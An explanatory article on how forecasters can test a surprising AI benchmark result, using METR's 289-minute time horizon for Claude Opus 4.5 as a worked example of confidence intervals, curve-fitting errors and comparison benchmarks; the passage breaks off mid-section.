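# Checking a surprising AI benchmark result against other benchmarks

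## What a surprising benchmark score can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. When a new model scores far above expectation, forecasters have to decide how much of the score to believe. They can do this with a consistency check, in which they compare the surprising score, called the headline result, with what the same model's scores on related measures would predict.

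In a much-discussed case from December 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. This means, roughly, that the model had an even chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person that long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* called it the highest score ever recorded. METR had added OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier. In a table that METR (2026) published with the next version of its task suite, that model has a time horizon of 173 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 289 minutes, two thirds higher. METR had measured a doubling in time horizons about every seven months since 2019, which is an increase of about a tenth per month.

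Either AI progress had accelerated or one measurement was off, and many people had a stake in which it was. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and AI companies compete for places on it.

METR had reported a wide confidence interval for its estimate, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty in an estimate, and METR calculates it by repeating its analysis on random resamplings of its tasks. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one main author acknowledged that the "true" value could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. One forecaster had already gone further, publicly judging from the model's other scores that the jump was largely due to chance.

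### What the measures report

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of tasks or questions a model gets right. MMLU, an exam covering subjects such as history, law, genetics and computer science, is scored this way. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, where random guessing earns 25%, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4%. These percentages don't show how much harder the newly solved questions were, or how many points the gain would be worth on a tougher exam. Accuracy also stops being informative near the top of the scale. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, so a model could improve a great deal without its MMLU score rising.

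An agentic coding suite is a benchmark in which a model must act over many steps to finish programming tasks. In SWE-bench, for example, the model receives a real project's code and a written description of a problem, searches and edits the files, and passes if the project's tests then pass. To do this, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can see at one time) and runs it on the test. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Like other accuracy figures, it doesn't show how difficult the tasks were, and passing tests is a weak standard for judging a piece of work. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mentions follow-up work in which agents did substantially worse under holistic marking than under automatic marking.

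The time horizon takes task difficulty into account. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success at every task length, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a way to express AI capability in human terms. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%.

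GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly chance on any one task.

Opus 4.5 set a record on one of the two horizons, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as older models. Its fitted curve was therefore unusually flat. The model did relatively well on long tasks but failed more of the short ones than its record would suggest.

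The time horizon measures task difficulty, though readers often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. The models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people did. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, since they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be marked by a program. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, it reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds, citing METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, that the tasks involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

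Later evidence supports at least the milder form of that complaint. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores with records of real work inside two AI companies. He found the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward, and 41 times too long for Google. METR has since widened its testing, in the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This evidence limits what we can infer about the economy from a time horizon. A consistency check addresses a separate question, which is whether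 METR measured Opus 4.5 correctly on METR's own kind of task.

A composite index is one capability score per model, estimated from many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A value means nothing on its own, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of any single test's quirks, but it also means that a model can be excellent in one field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI also computes scores by field. In its example, a model has a general score of 155 but maths results that would be expected at 160.

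### Four explanations

The most exciting explanation for a headline result far above trend is a broad real gain, where the model is better at most things and its headline score reflects that. Models clearly did improve broadly over several years, with gains on two very different tests. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU and could finish tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% and could finish tasks that take about four minutes.

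A narrow gain is a real improvement confined to one kind of task. An obvious source is reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models by rewarding correct results. They can do this wherever a program can check the result. METR's tasks can be checked this way, and METR concedes that it is hard to write automatically marked tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all. If a model had been trained on tasks very similar to the test, its score would reflect a real improvement on such tasks but would be weak evidence of its abilities elsewhere.

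A surprising score can also be due to chance. A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and another equally reasonable selection would have given a different score. The effect is largest when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, because few remain that can show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor model, from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

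A measurement artefact is a score difference caused by how a test was built, run, scored or reported, rather than by chance or the model's ability. METR has documented a few of its own. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Such an error can mislead forecasters because it raises the newest points on a chart more than the older ones, which looks like acceleration. The testing software, or harness, can also affect scores. When METR ran identical tasks on its old and new harnesses, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old one and 78 on the new one, and a task-by-task comparison suggested that the difference in its scores was more than noise.

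Each explanation would leave its own traces in the model's other results:

| Explanation | Benchmarks of similar tasks | Benchmarks of other abilities | The headline test, repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad real gain | Well above trend | Above trend | Stays high |
| Narrow gain | Above trend where the tasks closely match | Near trend | Stays high on the same kind of task, drops on a different mix |
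| Chance | Near trend | Near trend | Tends to fall back when the tasks are new |
| Measurement artefact | Near trend, unless they share the fault | Near trend | Stays high until someone fixes the fault |

Three of the four rows are similar in the middle columns. If a model's other scores are near trend, that is evidence against a broad gain, but it doesn't distinguish luck from a faulty test. It distinguishes a narrow gain from those two only if at least one comparison benchmark is similar enough to the headline test. Near-trend scores are evidence against a broad gain only when the other benchmarks have enough room for improvement to show one, which MMLU no longer has.

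More than one explanation can apply. Opus 4.5 could have been both clearly better than its predecessors and lucky with its tasks. The forecaster who blamed chance believed something like this. He thought 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic, which is far below 289 but still well above the 114 that METR had given Opus 4.1, the previous model in the line.

### Two ways of checking

In the online discussion after METR's announcement, the forecaster distinguished his own "black-box" check from another participant's "white-box" criticism. In a black-box check, the checker ignores how METR arrived at 289 minutes and asks only whether that number fits with the model's other results, such as its ECI and its score on an agentic coding suite. This requires only published scores, so anyone can do it within hours of a release.

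A white-box check looks at individual tasks and at the curve fit. The other participant wondered about failures on very short tasks. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, which together set where it falls and how steeply. METR acknowledges that it therefore cannot fit the easy end and the hard end separately. A few failures on tasks that take a person seconds pull the curve down at the easy end and flatten it. A flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length, and it may stay above 50% until a longer one. If this argument is right, a version of Claude that had passed all the shortest tasks would have had a longer 80% horizon but possibly a shorter 50% horizon, which is odd for a measure of ability.

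Participants also noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks, although the curve assumes that success declines with length. Length might be a flawed measure of difficulty. The pattern might equally reflect the type of task, since most of the 2-to-4-hour tasks were cybersecurity problems. The groups were also small. One participant counted just 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, so chance could produce strange patterns.

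A black-box comparison can show that a result is out of line, but not why. Inspecting the tasks can reveal a cause, but it cannot show whether the ability carries over to other tests, and someone who searches a small set of tasks for long enough will always find something peculiar. It makes sense to start with the comparison, which takes little effort, and to inspect the tasks if a disagreement remains. METR publishes its analysis code and data, which lets outsiders do that inspection.

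### The steps of the check

1. Read the error in the headline number. Find its confidence interval, and find out which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.
2. Choose comparison benchmarks that test a related ability and still have room to move. Prefer those that share neither tasks nor likely faults with the headline test.
3. Predict the headline result from the other scores, using either the rate at which earlier models in the same family improved or a composite index.
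4. Place the prediction inside the confidence interval, and allow for the prediction's own error. If the two figures are compatible, chance remains a live explanation; if they are far apart, it becomes a poor one.
5. Where a disagreement remains, look for the reason in the tasks, the harness, the scoring and the curve fit.
6. Revise the forecast, by less when the headline result is noisy and by more when independent measures agree with it.
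7. Write the verdict down with a number attached, and test it against later measurements of the same model and its successors.

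## Reading the error in the headline number

METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, is so wide that most sensible predictions would fall inside it. Before treating that as agreement, a forecaster should know which kinds of error the interval includes and which it leaves out. The error in accuracy scores is easier to interpret, and a consistency check usually has to consider it too, because many of the comparison scores are accuracies.

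### Accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the share of the whole pool that the model would get right, and the published accuracy is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

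√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 questions right. Then p(1 − p) is 0.16, dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so here it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. The formula works badly on very small tests and near the ends of the scale. A model that passes 30 tasks out of 30 has a calculated standard error of zero, which nobody should believe.

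The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the test provides less information than 9,622 independent questions would. For each pair of questions about the same passage, Miller's correction subtracts the model's average from its two scores and multiplies the results. If the model tends to pass or fail such questions together, most of these products are positive, and adding them in raises the standard error. For real results from Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which sets each of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test with far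 fewer questions per passage. An agentic coding suite with many tasks from the same software project could also have this problem.

Running the test repeatedly averages out the luck in individual answers, but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that answering every question twice lowers the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, answering six times lowers it by five ninths, and no amount of repetition lowers it by more than two thirds.

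Forecasters usually want to compare two models. Suppose an older model scored 76% on the same 500 questions. The simple method is to square the two standard errors, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. The interval for the four-point gain then runs from −1.1 to +9.1, so there may have been no gain. However, both models answered the same questions, and if those were unusually easy, they were probably easy for both. This shared effect cancels out when we subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the interval becomes 0.4 to 7.6, which suggests a real improvement.

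A paired comparison requires question-by-question results, or at least the correlation between the models' scores. Miller asks developers to publish these. An outsider who has only the two totals must use the wider interval, and should be cautious about calling small differences meaningful. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 independent questions even with pairing, while METR's suite has about 230 tasks.

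### From task results to a time horizon

A time horizon isn't an average, so the formulas above don't apply to it directly. METR starts from a curve for each AI model, which METR sets out in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so the predicted success rate depends on the ratio between the task's length and the horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as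 much as four unrelated tasks.

With h and β in hand, the horizon at any success rate q is

h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is a quarter. In December, METR gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which imply a β of a little under 0.6. At that slope, the odds of success fall by a third every time the task length doubles. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 60% chance of success on a task of about 2 hours 25 minutes, and a 40% chance at about 9 hours 38 minutes.

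The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% horizon must exceed the 50% horizon of 289 minutes by the same factor as the 50% horizon exceeds the 80% horizon. That puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, though METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. METR notes that because the curve cannot fit its two ends separately, a model's 80% horizon could even fall if the model got better at tasks near its 20% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but it wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". So Opus 4.5's weak 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement that can be used to check its strong 50% horizon.

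The resampling, or reshuffling, behind METR's confidence interval is called a bootstrap. METR draws task families at random, putting each back after drawing it, so that some families turn up twice and others not at all. It then draws tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task. It refits the curve to this imitation dataset and notes the horizon. After many rounds, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole families does the same job as Miller's correction for related questions. (Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain accuracy, but makes an exception for complicated estimates like this one.)

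The interval therefore reflects luck in the selection of tasks as well as luck in the attempts. METR thinks task selection matters most, and estimates that its effect is often a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit, and the upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap a lot even if one model is clearly better, because much of the luck in which tasks were chosen affects both. This makes the published intervals too wide for comparing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, just as the unpaired interval was too wide for comparing the two accuracies. It would be better to fit both models to each resampled set of tasks and look at the ratio of their horizons.

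### Errors outside the interval

Reshuffling the data can't reveal a mistake that every reshuffled version shares. In the March note, METR tested several such problems, mostly using Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any model at the time.

| Source of error | In the interval? | METR's estimate of the effect on recent 50% horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of two either way |
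| Choice of curve | No | Reasonable alternatives lower them by up to 35% |
| Noise in task lengths | No | Correcting it might lower them by about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Regularisation mistake | No | The correction lowered them by up to 20% |

The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success adds about ten times as much to the fitting error as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, as participants in the December discussion had suspected.

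METR demonstrated this by editing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The effect probably explains little of Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, because METR found that the edit substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the results, including curves capped at 99.5% success and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR then compared the methods by hiding one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models predicted best. Letting each model have its own slope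 apparently adds more noise than information, which is a reason not to read much into the unusual flatness of Opus 4.5's curve.

The regularisation mistake flattened the curves too. Regularisation adds a penalty to a fit to discourage extreme values, and METR's penalty discouraged steep slopes. The flatter curves lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and generally shortened it for weak ones. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, so the December figure for Opus 4.5 still contains it.

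METR's analysis also treats every task's length as exactly known. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Averaging over several people reduces the error, but many tasks had few successful attempts or none. In any noisy list, the largest values are disproportionately overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's records suggest. A strong model that solves a task recorded as 20 hours long may have solved one that takes 8 hours.

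When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent 50% horizons dropped by 10–15%. It then tried SIMEX, a method that adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number. Adding about as much noise as the data already contains sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. For models before Opus 4.5, METR found no substantial effect on 50% horizons, so the running example is near the point where this problem starts to matter.

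Applying all these reductions one after another would be wrong, because the errors from the curve and from the noisy task lengths seem to overlap and would be partly counted twice. The SIMEX correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% with the standard curve, but by only 6% with the shared slope, which had already produced a lower figure. On the full set of tasks, the four methods for which SIMEX gave an answer all gave corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

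METR notes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide. Most of the changes METR tried also lower the best models' 50% horizons, so for a record-setting model, the lower part of the interval deserves more weight than the bootstrap alone would give it.

### The edge of the suite

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours, according to Lee. The upper limit is 5.5 times the 12-hour estimate, while the estimate is only about 2.4 times the lower limit. Opus 4.5's interval is also lopsided in this direction, but less so.

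Opus 4.6 had solved some of the longest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ends. If a resampled dataset leaves out those failures, the fitted horizon rises sharply. Leaving out some of the long successes has less effect, because the many shorter tasks still constrain the curve. The lower limit is therefore much more certain than the upper one. The upper limit is also more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

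Small sets of tasks strongly affect the headline number. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement behind the 12-hour result is "extremely noisy."

Longer tasks are the remedy, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes some. Newsroom America says these are *estimated* to take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite. If METR had to estimate many of these lengths without timing anyone, the new tasks will improve the upper end of the curve but add more of the noise that the March note warned about.

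### Reanalyses from outside METR

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's results. The models fit the data equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Moss used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together from the candidates' right and wrong answers. Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude, far more than the factor of two METR found when it tried other curves.

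*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) applies the same general approach to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. The paper drops this assumption and converts human time into AI difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, requiring only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart.

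The new curves predicted held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals, which is direct evidence that the choice of curve can matter more than the bootstrap suggests. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old one.

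This is partly reassuring about Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian compared their curves with the shared-slope version, but METR's headline figures come from curves with separate slopes, so their result doesn't rule out the reduction of up to 35% that METR found with other curves. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is less certain because it falls just inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

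They also found that 83% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task mostly reproduces the first result, so thousands of attempts provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. METR's bootstrap accounts for much of this because it resamples whole tasks, but a standard error calculated as if every attempt were independent would be much too small.

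Item-response theory gives each AI an ability score that doesn't have to be expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). This is especially useful for a consistency check because even if someone doubts that "289 minutes" is the right label for Opus 4.5, the number can still be a good measure of how far the model is ahead of or behind others on this suite. The same may not hold for longer tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range.

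The other late reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the AI models' horizons and to the trend. This widened the confidence intervals by a modest 14%. A systematic error in the human times would have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%. That correction goes in the opposite direction to most of METR's corrections, so the *level* of the horizons could be too high or too low.

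The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense if an error affects all the models about equally, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, had similarly argued that many curves fit the data and still produce an exponential trend.

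When comparing Opus 4.5 with earlier models, an error in the human times that all the models share matters less than one that mainly inflates the newest results, as the regularisation mistake did. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time as well. Their faster times would make those tasks look too short, and so understate the horizons of the models that can do them. The public data can't settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it. AI wrote almost all of the analysis code, which is another reason to want an independent replication before relying on the exact percentages.

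## Choosing comparison benchmarks and judging their independence

Almost any two AI benchmarks rank models similarly, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Epoch AI compared its benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Because of this correlation, scores on other benchmarks can help check a surprising result, but several scores that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

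### What a comparison needs

A comparison benchmark is useful if its scores have risen with the headline measure across earlier models, but few benchmarks have a long record of this. According to one reader's notes, Epoch AI's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to predict METR's time horizons from one benchmark at a time. The median R² was 0.62, so a typical benchmark explained 62% of the variation in horizons, less than a composite of many benchmarks did. Some single benchmarks did better, but none of them had more than 13 models in common with METR, and the reader attributed this to noise.

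A track record can also look better than it is because it covers many years. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, and practically any benchmark would put those two in the right order. The forecaster in December 2025 had a harder problem, comparing models released months apart. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much of the agreement between benchmarks is due to time alone. On five common tests, release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. After Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Most of the agreement therefore remained, and a model that scored well for its release date on one test tended to do so on the others.

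The comparison benchmark must also leave room for models' scores to differ, and MMLU no longer does. Krakauer measures this by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. That spread shrinks towards zero as the best models approach a test's ceiling.

Who ran the test also matters. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, about half from sources other than the model's developer. They warn that developers' figures may be too favourable. Changing the harness can move a score by more than five points, and running the same prompts again can move it by one to three. A forecaster therefore learns very little from a developer's report of a three-point gain on a coding suite using a new harness. An outside group that runs every model the same way provides a better comparison, even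 if its scores are lower.

Finally, a comparison should not share errors with the result it is used to check. If METR's tasks happened to suit Opus 4.5, every statistic METR calculates from them will overstate the model's ability, and comparing those statistics will seem to confirm a lucky result. Comparisons can also share errors with each other even when they share none with METR, and a forecaster who counts them separately will then count the same mistake several times.

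### How much one factor explains

Researchers use factor analysis and principal component analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models' scores on many tests. The share of variance a factor explains is roughly the share of those differences that would disappear if every model had the same amount of that factor.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in models' benchmark scores. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance, and none explained more than 33%. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-copies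 from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591, and found a general factor that explained about two thirds of the variance on 12 tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), three components explained about 97% of the variance. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between three-factor and one-factor results partly to test selections that don't cover the relevant range of abilities. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, as one would expect if some general ability contributed to all of them.

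Later work mostly supports one large factor, but its size varies. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the ECI and found that the largest component explained about half the variance. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90% from 19 models and five tests, or 77% after removing the trend over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed two factors to explain over 90%.

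These shares depend on which models and tests go into the analysis, so forecasters can't treat any of them as a constant. In *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), for example, scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Bigger models did better on both tests, which hid a trade-off between the two. Forecasters mostly compare a handful of the newest models, so correlations from a broad population may not apply. In Krakauer's data, one component explained 92% of the variance on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The later group had four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

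Prediction errors are easier to use than shares of variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores they had collected and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a stricter test, they predicted the results of each of 27 models using only five of its own scores and data from before its release, and the median error was 4.83 points. So it isn't unusual for a new model to score five points above what its other results suggest, since about half of all predictions miss by that much.

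### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI found a second, smaller component in its data, which the researcher first described as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision". A colleague said it was just Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the remaining components looked like noise.

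This matters for the running example because Opus 4.5 is a Claude model and METR's suite consists largely of agentic software tasks. A forecaster should expect such a model to do a little better on METR's tasks than its general score implies, even without luck. Comparing each Claude model with its predecessors removes any advantage the whole line has always had, but not any recent growth in that advantage.

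Epoch AI describes two worlds in which a single component would dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all the tests, so a developer who improves it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them. How much a near-trend score on another benchmark counts against a headline result depends on which world is closer to ours. In the deep world, a model could hardly improve sharply on METR's tasks without improving on other tests, so ordinary scores on those tests would be strong evidence against a real jump. In the contingent world, a developer might have spent a year on long coding tasks alone, so an ordinary maths score would be only weak evidence against one. Epoch AI considers its Claude component a bit of evidence for the contingent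 world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data better evidence.

This is a reason to prefer comparisons that resemble the headline test. Krakauer looked for such groupings by removing the general factor from the five tests, then examining what was left. MATH still correlated with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, at 0.59, and GSM8K (school maths problems) with HumanEval (short programming exercises) at 0.53. Most of the other pairs became negatively correlated, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the general factor had been hiding specialised abilities. However, the average correlation after the removal was −0.24, and arithmetic alone would produce about that. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of a model's scores must roughly sum to zero, which pushes the average correlation towards −0.25 whatever the tests measure.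 The two positive pairs are more informative, though they are also based on 19 models.

Benchmarks with different names and authors can also share errors. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. After accounting for a general ability and a separate ability on each benchmark, they found that answers to some questions were still more correlated than expected. These correlations linked questions from different benchmarks, and Hardy and colleagues attribute them to overlapping abilities and shared faults in evaluation.

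The top of the table was especially unreliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by estimated general ability, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Their data come from a leaderboard full of variants of the same open models, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a comparison of a few flagship products. But a headline result is usually a record, and noise affects a ranking most at the top.

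### Ranking the usual comparisons

The table lists the comparisons that people most often make with METR's 50% horizon, from the least independent to the most.

| Comparison | What it shares with the 50% horizon | What a disagreement can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's 80% horizon | The same attempts and the same fitted curve | A steep or flat curve |
| METR's accuracy | The same attempts, tasks and harness | An effect of the curve fit or of how METR weights tasks |
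| An agentic coding suite | The kind of work, marking by program, developers' training priorities | Luck or faults in METR's tasks, or a gain confined to them |
| The ECI | Some of the abilities tested | A gain that isn't broad |
| A maths or vision benchmark | Very little | Not much, unless the forecaster expected a very broad gain |

A test can have entirely separate errors but little to do with long software tasks, so the most independent comparison is not necessarily the best one. The agentic coding suite and the ECI are the most useful of the five, though they aren't fully independent of each other, since SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, is an input to the ECI. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also indicates how much this suite overlaps with other tests. It selected from 54 benchmarks one at a time, always adding the one least correlated with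 those already chosen. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already chosen, and SWE-bench Verified was the first to reach that threshold.

A forecaster should also check that the index doesn't already include the headline result. Epoch AI mentions METR's time horizons in its comparison of benchmarks and describes the benchmarks it compared as inputs to the ECI, so the ECI may include METR's result. One result among the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines would make little difference, and an ECI value from before METR's announcement can't include it.

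METR's own 80% horizon belongs at the bottom for independence, because it comes from the same two-number curve as the 50% horizon. Together, the two published horizons determine the curve's slope β:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

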